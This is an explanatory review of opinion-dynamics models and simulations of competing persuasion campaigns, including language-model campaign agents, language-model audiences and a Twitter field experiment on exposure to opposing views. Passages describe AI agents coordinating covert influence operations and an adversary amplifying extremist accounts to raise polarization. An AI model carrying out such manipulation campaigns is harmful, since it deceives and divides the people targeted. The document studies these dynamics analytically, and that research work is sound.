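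Bounded confidence can produce separate clusters without any campaign. For the version where people meet in pairs and opinions start evenly spread from −1 to +1, *How can extremism prevail* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) gives a rule of thumb: the number of clusters is about 1 divided by the limit, rounded down. A limit of 0.4 gives two clusters and a limit of 0.6 gives one. The threshold for consensus depends on the version. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) puts it at about a fifth of the scale's length for large populations in which everyone is connected.

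Two opposed media sources can reduce the number of opinion clusters while polarizing the audience. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (2026) reports that simulations with two media agents always ended in one or two major clusters. The media agents pulled people into two camps when the confidence limit was below a critical value, and the population reached consensus when it was above that value.

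### The relative agreement model

The relative agreement model of Deffuant and colleagues adds differences in certainty. Each person has an opinion *x* and an uncertainty *u*, and the range from *x* − *u* to *x* + *u* represents the views that person takes seriously. Extremists start at the ends of the scale with low uncertainty, while moderates start across the rest of it with higher uncertainty. The model repeatedly picks two people at random and calculates the influence of each on the other. For speaker *i* and listener *j*, the calculation has three steps:

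1. Find the overlap between their ranges: *h* = min(*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ) − max(*x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ).
2. Calculate the relative agreement, *r* = *h*/*u*ᵢ − 1. It is 1 if the speaker's whole range lies inside the listener's and 0 if half of it does.
3. If *r* is positive, move the listener's opinion by *μr*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) and the listener's uncertainty by *μr*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ). Otherwise, change nothing.

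The constant *μ* sets how much people change at each meeting. Suppose *μ* is 0.5. A moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.2 meets an extremist at +1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The extremist's range lies entirely inside the moderate's, so *r* is 1. The moderate moves to +0.5, and her uncertainty falls to 0.65. The extremist doesn't move, because the overlap between their ranges, 0.2, is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty.

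The moderate's range now runs from −0.15 to +1.15, so an extremist at −1 can no longer influence her. If she had met that extremist first, she would have moved to −0.5 and stopped listening to the other side. The order of the messages can therefore determine where a person ends up, even when both campaigns are equally persuasive and equally common.

### Three outcomes with equal numbers of extremists

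Deffuant and colleagues ran the model with 200 people and equal numbers of extremists at each end. They found three outcomes, depending mainly on the moderates' starting uncertainty. When that uncertainty was 0.4 and extremists made up 20% of the population, 96% of the moderates stayed away from the extremes. At 1.2, with 25% extremists, 43% of the moderates went to the positive end and 56% to the negative end. At 1.4, with 10% extremists, 98% of the moderates went to the negative end.

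The same outcomes appear in a simpler model by Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*. In this smooth version of bounded confidence, influence fades gradually with distance. A listener at *x* with uncertainty *u* gives an opinion at *x*′ the weight

*g* = exp(−((*x* − *x*′)/*u*)²)

and moves to (*x* + *gx*′)/(1 + *g*). The listener's uncertainty moves towards the speaker's by the same formula. The table shows three runs with 100 moderates and five extremists at each end, whose uncertainty was 0.05. The second column applies the formula to a single meeting. The indicator is close to 0 when the moderates stay away from the extremes, 0.5 when they split between them and 1 when they all go to one end.

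| Moderates' starting uncertainty | Where a moderate at 0 moves after meeting an extremist at +1 | Outcome | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays at 0 | Extremists attract only a few moderates | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Each end attracts about half the moderates | 0.53 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | The −1 end attracts all the moderates | 0.83 |

Moderates who resist the extremes don't necessarily agree with each other. When people take only a narrow range of opinions seriously, they tend to form several clusters, so the indicator can be low even when opinion is fragmented. If the moderates split between the two ends, the average stays near 0 and the variance approaches its maximum. If they all move to one end, which can happen even when the campaigns are equal, the variance among them is small but the average is extreme.

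In both models, people only move towards the opinions that influence them, so an audience can polarize even if nobody moves away from a message (a backfire effect).

### How chance breaks the symmetry

The drift to one end begins when moderates who are open to opinions across most of the scale mainly influence each other and gather near the centre. Their uncertainty falls as they do so. Random differences in starting opinions and in who meets whom leave this cluster slightly off centre, for instance at +0.1.

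In the relative agreement model, an extremist influences only those moderates whose range includes the extremist's opinion. A cluster at +0.1 therefore stops responding to the −1 end once its uncertainty falls to 1.1, but responds to the +1 end until its uncertainty falls to 0.9. Between those values, only the +1 campaign has any effect. Sometimes a moderate meets an extremist at +1 and jumps towards +1. The other moderates pull that person back but move a little themselves, so the cluster drifts towards +1.

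If the cluster is almost exactly at the centre, it loses contact with both ends at about the same time and stays at the centre. This happened when Deffuant and colleagues repeated the run that had sent 98% of moderates to the negative end, using the same settings but different random draws. Only one moderate joined an extreme in the repeated run.

The model treats both ends alike, so each should win equally often over many runs. As in the *q*-voter model, the results would then average 0 even when individual runs are one-sided.

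Chance matters less in a large audience, because one person's change of opinion barely moves a large cluster. Deffuant (2006), in *Comparing Extremism Propagation Patterns in Continuous Opinion Models*, used the relative agreement model and found that when everyone could meet everyone, populations of 2,500 drifted to one end less often than populations of 400. But a slight imbalance in starting opinions can also send the population to one end, even in equations for the same model that leave out random variation. In those equations, a perfectly even start gives a symmetrical result.

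It is unclear how often this drift occurs. Researchers who later rebuilt the relative agreement model from its published equations also obtained all three outcomes. But in their simulations, drift to one end was never the usual result, and it required many extremists, whereas in the original results it occurred mostly when there were few. The later work supports the claim that equal campaigns can produce a one-sided result, but not the original estimates of when they do.

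The results also depend on whether confident speakers make their listeners more certain. In a version of the bounded confidence model where uncertainty never changes, Deffuant and colleagues found that moderates split towards both ends only when their uncertainty was about 0.4 or 0.5. Above 1.2, they always stayed around the centre. Huet and Mathias (2018) note in *Few Self-Involved Agents Among Bounded Confidence Agents Can Change Norms* that moderates with fixed and very large uncertainties never settle into clusters, although the overall distribution of opinions remains stable. Their own model also lets some people move away from those they disagree with.

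### Stronger persuasion and different networks

More persuasive extremists make a split towards both ends more likely. Deffuant used a bounded-confidence model where uncertainty could change, and raised *μ*, the strength of influence in each meeting, from 0.3 to 0.7. The population then always split if the moderates' uncertainty was above 0.6 and extremists made up more than 4%. With a high *μ*, a few meetings can turn a moderate into an extremist before other moderates pull that person back. Better persuasion on both sides might therefore polarize an audience even if neither side gains an advantage. However, a higher *μ* also makes moderates influence each other more, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better campaigning.

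Networks with few links per person also make a split more likely. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant placed people on a grid where each had eight neighbours. With equal numbers of extremists at each end, the population never drifted to a single extreme. Extremists quickly converted the people around them, and the resulting patches grew until they met patches of the opposite opinion.

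Amblard and Deffuant then varied the number of links in a network of 1,000 people. They used settings under which opinions drifted to one end when everyone was connected. With few links, the population split between the two ends. Above a critical number of links, the moderates could first gather in the centre and then drift together to one end. Networks with more random, long-distance links needed fewer links per person for this to happen.

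Deffuant found a similar contrast between networks with the same average number of links. On a grid of 400 people with four neighbours each, people were an average of 10 steps apart, compared with 4.25 in a random network. In the relative agreement model, drift to one end was much more common in the random network. It was less common in a network with a few highly connected hubs than in the random network, even though the average distance was only 3.6 steps. Most people in the hub network had just two links, so one extremist neighbour could easily convert them. People with few other contacts may be similarly vulnerable to an AI persuasion swarm, which could supply several of the voices they hear.

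### Rival outlets that respond to each other

The extremists in these models don't respond to their rivals, but the media outlets in *Influence of media on collective debates* (Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala, 2013) do. People in that model follow a bounded-confidence rule when they hear from friends or from a randomly chosen outlet. Each outlet shifts its message towards or away from that of the most popular outlet it is linked to, depending on the type of link.

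When all outlets imitated each other, people reached full consensus once they tolerated differences of about half the scale. When half the links between outlets were rivalrous, people never reached consensus, and opinions were most concentrated at an intermediate level of tolerance. At low tolerance, people ignored anyone who disagreed with them, and opinions fragmented. Opinions also fragmented at high tolerance, where people listened to everyone, including outlets that kept moving apart, and the clusters of opinion shifted continually without merging.

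This result weakens the idea that hearing both sides is enough to bring people together. In the model, even people who trusted every outlet equally remained divided, because they heard one outlet at a time and the outlets kept changing their positions. However, the model assumes that rival outlets try to differ from the most popular one. Campaigns competing for the same undecided people might instead adopt more similar positions.

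### Evidence from people

Averaging models have the best empirical support. The 2017 tutorial notes that experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an averaging model in which people keep some attachment to their starting opinion, for small and medium-sized groups. For example, someone who starts at −0.5, gives that opinion 20% of the weight and divides the rest equally between campaigns at −1 and +1 settles at −0.1, not 0.

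Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues compared an averaging model's predictions with opinions they estimated from tweets. The correlation was 0.43 for users discussing a 2016 US presidential debate, 0.78 for those discussing Brexit, and 0.78 for those discussing France's yellow-vest protests. These correlations don't establish that the accounts users followed changed users' opinions, because people also choose to follow accounts they already agree with.

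The model's estimates also show that the side with more bots doesn't always have more influence. In the debate data, strongly pro-Trump bots outnumbered strongly anti-Trump bots by 260 to 136, but the model estimated that the bots together moved average opinion away from Trump, from 0.58 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 meant full support. The anti-Trump bots posted more often. When the researchers gave every user the same posting rate in the model, the bots moved average opinion slightly towards Trump. In the Brexit data, the model estimated that 5,854 bots had almost no effect on average opinion.

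The evidence for the models with extremists is much weaker. None of these simulations uses values for uncertainty or *μ* measured in people, and Deffuant and colleagues wrote in 2002 that further work was needed to relate the model to real social processes. They later cited experiments in which groups had to reach a consensus through free discussion. The groups usually settled on a position more extreme than the average of their members' initial opinions. The members with the most extreme views were generally also the most certain, and when they weren't, the shift didn't occur.

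That pattern fits the assumption that certainty gives extremists influence. But the smooth model often didn't produce the consensus that the real groups reached, so Deffuant and colleagues modified it. The experiments also involved discussion within a group, not two organized campaigns competing for an audience, so they don't test the prediction that equal campaigns can pull everyone to one side.

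## Two language-model campaigns in a simulated population

The models described so far reduce each campaign message to a number. With large language models, researchers can instead simulate campaigns that write messages and audiences that read them and reply in words. Two studies that share an author used language models for the campaigns. Polarization rose in the first, where the audience followed a numerical rule, and fell in the second, where the audience also consisted of language models.

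### Language-model campaigns with a numerical audience

In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025) had one language model spread misinformation and another debunk it. The topics included claims that the Earth is flat and that the Moon is made of cake. The audience was a network of 50 nodes, each with an opinion between −1 and +1. At the start, 20 nodes sided with the debunker, 10 sided with the misinformation agent and 20 were neutral.

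The two campaigns took turns sending messages, and a third model judged how strong each message was. The audience was more likely to reject strong misinformation, while strong debunking used up more of the debunking side's limited resources. The audience updated its opinions using a version of the bounded confidence rule, and the table shows those opinions after 100 rounds.

| Confidence limit | Sided with the debunker (40% at the start) | Sided with the misinformation agent (20% at the start) | Reported polarization |
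|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% | about 40% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 35% | about 70% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | about 80% |

With a wide limit, both campaigns gained supporters and the neutral group almost disappeared. This is the reverse of what bounded confidence models usually predict, which is that people who listen to a wider range of opinions end up closer together. The update rule that Qasmi and colleagues print may explain the difference. When node *n* influences its neighbour *m*, and their opinions are less than *μ* apart, the neighbour's opinion becomes

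*O*ₘ + *μ*(*O*ₘ − *O*ₙ)

Suppose *μ* is 0.9, the neighbour's opinion is 0.2 and the opinion of the node influencing it is 0.5. The rule as printed moves the neighbour to −0.07, further from that node. The usual rule reverses the two opinions in the bracket and would move the neighbour closer. If the simulation used the rule as printed, neighbours pushed each other apart, and the campaigns may have had little to do with the polarization. If the sign is a misprint, the campaigns are a more likely cause. A run with no campaigns would help settle this, but Qasmi and colleagues don't report one.

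Qasmi and colleagues also tested having the debunker use more of its resources early, making its messages 20% stronger than usual for the first 20 rounds. Its support peaked at 52%, compared with 50% in the ordinary runs, a difference of one node in 50. Polarization rose sharply during those rounds and then gradually fell. The researchers conclude that an early surge risks exhausting the debunker's resources and weakening its influence later. But resources ran down so fast that these runs were stopped after 50 rounds, so they provide little evidence about later influence. The measure of message strength is also unreliable. When two judge models scored the same messages, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

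### An audience of language models

Nasim and Fay replaced the numerical audience with 30 language-model agents. Each agent's persona specifies an age range, occupation, location, news habit and writing style. Each agent also follows four others and has an opinion, written as a short piece of text. In every round, it reads the opinions of those four agents and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrites its own opinion. Its first opinion stays in its instructions as an anchor.

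The researchers assigned the agents' starting attitudes because, in a pilot where agents chose their own, all of them hedged and there was no disagreement to study. In the main experiment, more agents started out rejecting the claim than accepting it, and the rest were undecided. After each run, a separate model scored the texts from −1 for full rejection to +1 for full acceptance. A larger model rescored 320 of them, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93.

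Two further agents ran the campaigns. The proponent had to argue that a claim was true, and the challenger had to argue that it was false. Each could make 250 deliveries over 25 rounds, and each delivery took one message to one randomly chosen agent. The average audience member therefore received about eight messages from each side. Before writing, a campaign agent saw its own last message, how many agents its rival had just reached and five current opinions from the audience. Eight rounds without campaign messages followed, to show whether any effect lasted.

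Nasim and Fay tested each of eight claims with no campaign, with each campaign alone and with both. They completed 992 runs, including further experiments on timing and network structure. Each run produced 1,020 audience opinions and at most 50 campaign messages, so most of what the agents read came from each other.

### When both campaigns push the same way

The two campaigns moved opinion in opposite directions on only three of the eight claims. The table compares average opinion after the quiet rounds with average opinion in the matched run that had no campaign.

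| Claim | Did the messages argue the assigned side? | Effect on average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the claim is false | No campaign raised it |
| 5G networks harm health | The proponent asserted the claim in 7% of its messages and hedged in 55% | Proponent: brief rise. Challenger: lasting fall. Both: no detectable change |
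| Genetically modified foods pose distinctive risks | Mostly, on both sides | Proponent: brief rise. Challenger: lasting fall |
| Remote work lowers productivity; social media harms adolescents' mental health; economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | Mostly, on both sides | Opposite directions for the two campaigns. Both: in between or near zero |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | The challenger argued for the claim in 22% of its messages | Every campaign raised it |
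| Vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths | The challenger argued for the claim in 58% of its messages | Every campaign raised it |

The model assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism typically began by writing "I will not argue that MMR causes autism" and then debunked the claim. The audience therefore heard two debunking campaigns, one of which was mislabeled as supporting the claim. Nasim and Fay discovered this by having another model classify every message without telling it which side had sent it. Without that check, the result would have looked like a misinformation campaign that backfired.

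Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the campaign messages. A model that followed its instructions more readily might have produced a real contest between the two campaigns, and an operator who wanted a swarm to spread the MMR claim would presumably look for such a model.

Messages that argued the wrong side don't explain all the results. The challenger on nuclear power argued for the claim in fewer than a quarter of its messages, yet it raised acceptance by 0.08. On genetically modified foods, both campaigns largely argued their assigned sides, but the proponent's gains disappeared while the challenger's lasted. The audience seems to have leaned towards the better-supported answer, since even with no campaign it drifted towards rejecting the false claims and accepting the well-supported ones. Equal budgets are therefore not enough to make campaigns cancel out when the audience already favours one side,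 as the work on tipping in language-model populations also suggests.

On 5G, the proponent had no lasting effect by itself, but when it ran alongside the challenger, the challenger's lasting effect was no longer detectable. The sum of their separate effects would not have predicted this. It may mean that hedged messages weaken a rival's argument even when they persuade nobody, but with 16 runs per condition, it could also be noise.

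### Smaller gaps between communities

The variance in the audience's opinions fell by 29% to 45% even with no campaign. Every kind of campaign, one-sided or two-sided, reduced it further on all eight claims and in every type of network that Nasim and Fay tried.

The researchers' explanation is that the agents furthest from a message move the most. The same mechanism can work with two campaigns. Recipients were chosen at random, so agents at both ends of the scale heard from the side they disagreed with and moved toward it. Simple averaging of opinions gives a similar result when everyone pays equal attention to two opposed sources.

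In another experiment, Nasim and Fay divided the agents into two communities, one made up almost entirely of agents who rejected the claim and the other more mixed. Agents were four times as likely to follow someone in their own community as someone in the other. The table shows the variance between the two communities without a campaign.

| Claim | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Growth can be decoupled from emissions | 0.20 | 0.13 |
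| Vaccination has reduced child deaths | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Campaigns reduced the variance between communities by a further 0.05 to 0.08, whether one side campaigned or both did. The only exception was on decoupling, where the challenger campaigning alone reduced it by 0.03. The variance within communities changed by at most 0.03, and usually by less than 0.01. These figures imply that, on decoupling, the gap between the communities' averages shrank from 0.89 to about 0.7 with no campaign, and to about 0.5 when both sides campaigned.

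Most of that narrowing came from the proponent, which raised the rejecting community's average by about 0.25. The challenger barely moved the other community. Agents who already rejected the claim had little room to move further toward the challenger's position, and the challenger failed to persuade the rest.

This is the clearest evidence from any of these simulations that rival campaigns can bring communities closer together, but it has two important limits. The campaigns really opposed each other on only one of the three claims, decoupling. Both argued against the MMR claim, and the challenger often argued for the vaccination claim. Because delivery was random, each campaign also reached both communities. Nasim and Fay didn't test campaigns that concentrate on people who already lean their way, as real ones often do.

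### Why no pair of schedules is stable

Nasim and Fay also varied when each side used its budget. They used the decoupling claim, on which the audience drifted least without a campaign. An early campaign used its whole budget in rounds 1 to 9 and a late one in rounds 17 to 25, and both reached almost every agent in each of those rounds. A sustained campaign reached 10 agents in each of the 25 rounds.

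The table gives the average opinion at the end of each contest, minus the average with no campaign. The proponent tries to raise this number and the challenger tries to lower it. Nasim and Fay report three of the values. The fourth, for a late proponent against an early challenger, follows from the average difference they report between matching and non-matching schedules.

| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
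|---|---|---|
| **Proponent early** | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| **Proponent late** | about +0.09 | +0.03 |

A pair of schedules is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own, which game theorists call a pure-strategy equilibrium. Here no pair is stable:

1. If both spend early, the proponent gains by moving to late, which raises the result from +0.06 to +0.09.
2. The challenger then gains by moving to late as well, which lowers it to +0.03.
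3. The proponent now gains by going back to early, which raises it to +0.15.
4. The challenger follows, and both are spending early again.

The proponent always does better by campaigning when its rival is quiet, and the challenger does better by campaigning at the same time as the proponent. Adding the sustained schedule doesn't create a stable pair of schedules. If these estimates are right, each side should keep its timing unpredictable.

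All nine combinations of schedules left the audience more accepting of the claim than it would have been with no campaign. Two campaigns with equal budgets didn't cancel out in their effect on average acceptance, although they came close when both spent late. The estimates are rough because most combinations had only eight runs. Margins of error ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, so the smallest effects could be zero. When Nasim and Fay resampled their runs, 81% of the resamples had no stable pair of schedules. The early and late schedules also produced the same cycle on the vaccination claim and in the network with two opposed communities.

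Numerical agents behaved differently when Nasim and Fay replayed the same deliveries to a bounded-confidence population, in which every message gave its recipient a fixed push. The side that spoke last had the advantage, so both sides did best to spend late, and neither had a reason to change its schedule. Two campaigns with the same schedule cancelled out in their effect on the average opinion because their pushes were equal and opposite.

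Nasim and Fay suggest that language-model agents interpret each message in light of what they have already read, so the effects of messages don't simply add up. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the contrast shows that a model in which each message has a fixed effect can overstate how reliably competing campaigns cancel out.

### Simulations in which campaigns increased polarization

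Polarization rose in a simulation where a single adversary controlled extremists on both sides. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) used language-model agents on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter. The adversary took over up to six accounts, moved each to the end of the scale it already leaned towards, and made it post far more often. Variance rose most when the adversary spread these accounts across communities so that each community heard an extreme version of the view it already favoured.

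In this experiment, a single operator wanted the division, and there were no rivals. But two rivals who each tried to energize their own supporters could place their messages in much the same way, and the audience would see little difference. Targeting is therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement with Nasim and Fay, whose campaigns sent messages to everybody at random.

Persistence is another plausible reason. The extremists had their largest effect when they never changed their minds. When they could be persuaded, polarization often moved back towards its normal level. Nasim and Fay's campaigns, by contrast, stopped after 25 rounds, and everyone in their audience remained open to persuasion.

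Part of the increase in polarization that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured is automatic, because their variance includes the extremists themselves. They also tested moderators who always argued against the dominant view among their neighbours. These moderators reduced polarization when the extremists were active, though not to its original level, and could increase it when there were no extremists.

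A one-sided campaign also widened disagreement in a much larger simulator. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated 10,000 civilians on a social media platform, with and without 1,000 covert operators. A hidden manager guided the operators, and each campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. A language model judged each post that a civilian saw, and a formula then changed the civilian's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. The size of the change was the product of six factors:

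- how persuasive the post was
- how far the civilian trusted its source
- how easily that civilian changed opinion
- how often the civilian had already seen the post
- how confident the judge was about the post's position
- a fixed rate for the topic

Across 13 matched pairs of runs, a campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.34 more than the baseline. The spread of opinion rose from 3.87 to 4.71. A second campaign, which promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, moved each by about 0.13 and raised the spread from 1.91 to 2.00.

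The formula probably accounts for much of this. The push doesn't shrink as a civilian gets closer to the message's position, so it doesn't draw people toward a common view. Differences in exposure and trust then spread their views apart. About half the civilians had at least one recorded interaction involving an operator's account.

IO Factory's published runs contain no rival campaign, and Olejnik and colleagues leave counter-campaigns to future work. Under their formula, two opposed posts of equal strength would largely cancel out for a civilian who saw both. If different civilians saw different campaigns, the average opinion could stay about the same while opinions moved even further apart.

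The University of Southern California study *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) also tested only one side. Ten agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, half of whom opposed their message. According to a summary of the paper, the agents coordinated almost as well when they were just told who their teammates were as when they could plan together. USC Viterbi warns in a press release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), that such agents could deepen political polarization. But the main finding is about how easily one campaign can organize itself, and without an opposing team, the experiment could not show what happens when two campaigns do so at once.

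### A simulated election with bots on both sides

The largest simulated contest between real opponents was a student competition, described in *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026). In it, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to influence a fictional presidential election. The organizers assigned teams alternately to the two candidates, Victor Hawthorne and Marina Castillo. Each team could run up to 40 bots, and over four weeks the bots wrote about seven million posts, or 60% of everything on the platform. The 4,000 voters were language-model agents with their own backgrounds and political leanings.

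Hawthorne won. When the organizers reran the election without the teams' posts, the vote shifted by 1.7% and Castillo won, according to UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025). If the posts caused that shift, the effects of two sides with equal numbers of teams almost cancelled out in the vote share but still changed the winner.

The organizers treat the result as proof that the bots swung the election, but they report only one rerun. Simulated voters can behave differently between runs with the same setup. If each of the 4,000 votes were a coin toss, the shares in two identical elections would typically differ by about one percentage point. The difference would be smaller if voters had settled loyalties and could be larger if they influenced each other. Several reruns with the bots and several without them would show whether 1.7% is unusual.

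The teams' tactics are more informative. Some gained influence by posting while their rivals were offline, much as Nasim and Fay's proponent did best when its opponent was quiet. Teams also found it easier to provoke reactions against a candidate than to build support for one. Of the 42 students who described their strategies before the competition, five planned to stir up conflict, for instance with extremist characters who would make the other side look unreasonable.

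The scoring rewarded likes and reposts, and seven students later said they had given up subtle persuasion for spam. Vassar and colleagues don't report whether the voters became more polarized or more hostile to each other, though such tactics might affect both.

Averages and election results can also hide movement in both directions. To detect this, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) places two opposed persuaders in a network of language-model agents and tracks which agents switch sides.

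### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models tend to agree with each other more readily than people do. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, each discussing one of 107 controversial topics. Participants gave a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after exchanging posts and chatting with each of the others in turn. The researchers then gave language models the participants' demographic details and starting opinions, and had the models hold the same discussions.

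The spread of private opinions within a group, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. Both moved towards the views of whoever they were talking to, but the agents moved further than people did. One participant distrusted mainstream news organizations at the start and still criticized them in the last round, while the Llama agent playing that person finished at the opposite end of the scale.

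This weakens Nasim and Fay's variance results as evidence about people. Their matched baseline removes the convergence that happens without a campaign, but it can't correct for agents that are too easily persuaded by a campaign message. In a two-sided contest, such agents would move toward the middle from both ends. Rival campaigns might also bring people closer together, but probably by less than in the simulation. Nasim and Fay present their findings as facts about artificial populations, not human ones.

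The measurement may exaggerate convergence as well. Nasim and Fay treat an agent's text as its opinion. Berjawi and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, recorded numerical opinions and written justifications separately while a biased minority tried to influence a neutral population. In some cases, the agents' wording became closely aligned although their numerical opinions moved only moderately.

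Newer models don't necessarily simulate people more realistically. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) assigned agents to opposite sides of an issue and compared five models. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side. With discussion, the division between the two sides collapsed in populations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but persisted in populations of the older GPT-4.1 and of Gemini 3.7 Flash. A fifth of the Claude Opus 5 agents crossed the midpoint. The same two campaigns could therefore appear to unite an audience or leave it divided, depending on which model simulated the audience.

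The study also tried conditions meant to increase polarization, such as having agents attend only to the most compelling peer or strongly favour arguments that fitted their existing views. None of the populations tested became polarized. If simulated populations rarely polarize even under these conditions, the fact that they didn't polarize under rival campaigns is weak evidence that real people wouldn't.

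Training on human conversations can reduce the problem. After Chuang and colleagues trained the Llama model on transcripts from other groups in their experiment, the spread of its private opinions fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure of 0.10. Some differences remained, however, and the conversations lasted under half an hour, with no organized campaigns. Repeating Nasim and Fay's contest with an audience trained this way would help show how much of the narrowing between communities came from the campaigns and how much from the models' readiness to agree.

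## Whether opposing messages push people away

Repulsion, or backfire, is movement away from the position a message argues for. If it is common, two balanced campaigns can drive people apart even when everybody hears both. A person at −0.5 who gives each post a weight of 0.1 ends slightly nearer the middle if both campaigns' posts attract her. If a post at +1 instead repels her just as strongly, she moves to −0.65, and a post at −1 then attracts her to −0.685. Someone who starts at +0.5 and is repelled by the post at −1, then attracted by the post at +1, ends at +0.685. Their average is still 0, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.37.

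### A model with repulsion built in

*A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to opinions on several topics at once. A person's opinions form a vector *u*, a list with one number per topic. The sign of each number shows which side the person takes, and its size shows how strong or important the opinion is. The squares of the numbers add up to 1, so someone who comes to care more about one topic must care less about the others.

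A message is a vector *v* of the same kind. The dot product *u*·*v*, which multiplies the two lists topic by topic and adds the results, measures how far the person agrees with the message. After hearing it, the person's opinions become

*u* + *η*(*u*·*v*)*v*

rescaled to length one, where *η* is the strength of the message. A person who agrees with the message overall moves towards it, and a person who disagrees moves away.

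Suppose the first topic is gun control and the second is public transport. One person is at (0.6, 0.8) and another at (−0.6, 0.8), so they disagree about gun control but both favour public transport. A campaign for gun control sends the message (1, 0), with *η* = 1.

1. The dot products are 0.6 and −0.6.
2. Adding the message in those proportions gives (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.8).
3. Both vectors have a length of about 1.44, and dividing by it gives (0.83, 0.55) and (−0.83, 0.55).

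The gap between the two on gun control has grown from 1.2 to 1.66. They still agree on public transport, but it now matters less to both of them.

If a rival campaign then sends the opposite message, (−1, 0), both the message and the dot products change sign. These changes offset each other, so the second message has the same effect as a repeat of the first, and the two people move to (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32). In this model, two exactly opposed campaigns therefore never cancel out, but have the same effect as one campaign that sends twice as many messages.

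In the model, a campaigner also can't win over an opponent by arguing directly. The campaigner has to start with other topics on which they agree and move the opponent gradually. Hązła and colleagues think much real persuasion works like this, though they concede that treating a message and its opposite as equivalent may look cynical.

### Two influencers with different messages

Rival campaigns rarely send exactly opposite messages, so Hązła and colleagues also study two influencers with different fixed messages, *v* and *v*′. At each step, one of them, chosen at random, addresses the whole population. The result depends on the correlation between the messages, *v*·*v*′, which ranges from −1 to 1.

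If the correlation is above zero, everyone whose opinions aren't neutral towards both messages ends up in one of two regions, either between *v* and *v*′ or between their opposites, −*v* and −*v*′. If it is above

1/√(2 + *η*)

the split is complete. Any two people end up either agreeing on every topic or disagreeing on every topic. The threshold is about 0.58 when *η* is 1, and never more than 0.71. Since reversing a message doesn't change its effect, a correlation below −0.58 has the same result, which would cover two parties with opposite positions on most topics. If the starting opinions are evenly balanced, the two camps are about the same size.

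The camps also disagree about topics that were unconnected before the campaigns began. Models with one opinion scale can't represent this pattern, called issue alignment. It occurs in the geometric model because each message ties several topics together, as when an advertisement for electric cars also appeals to liberal social values.

The exception is when the two messages have a correlation of exactly zero, for instance when two campaigns agree on one topic and disagree on another that matters equally to both. Each person then keeps their initial stance for or against each message, so four groups can persist. Simulations suggest the complete split occurs at any other correlation, though Hązła and colleagues haven't proved this.

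People in the model don't talk to each other, and everybody hears every message. The split therefore depends on repulsion alone, not on echo chambers or unequal exposure. Hązła and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter to support their assumption of repulsion.

### A month of posts from the other party

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports that experiment. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, using ten policy questions to place each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations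 and nonprofit groups on the other side.

About 65% of the invited Democrats and 57% of the invited Republicans accepted. The researchers also paid participants to take weekly quizzes. About 62% of those who followed an account could answer all the questions about its posts each week, and half could identify an animal picture it had posted and later deleted.

The table shows how far people's opinions moved compared with those of people who received no invitation. Positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, based on the reported test statistics.

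| | Republicans, following a liberal account | Democrats, following a conservative account |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Those who followed the account throughout | +0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |
| Those who also answered every quiz question correctly | +0.60 (0.14 to 1.06) | −0.14 (−0.51 to 0.23) |

The first row is the most reliable. The others aren't separate evidence, because they are the effect of the invitation divided by roughly the share of people who complied. This calculation assumes that the invitation affected only those people. The estimate of 0.60 therefore assumes that the whole effect came from 53 Republicans, and that a month of posts had no effect on those who missed even one question.

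The first row implies that the gap between the parties grew by about 0.14 points. Nearly all of the increase came from Republicans, so the experiment supports repulsion on only one side, while the geometric model requires it on both.

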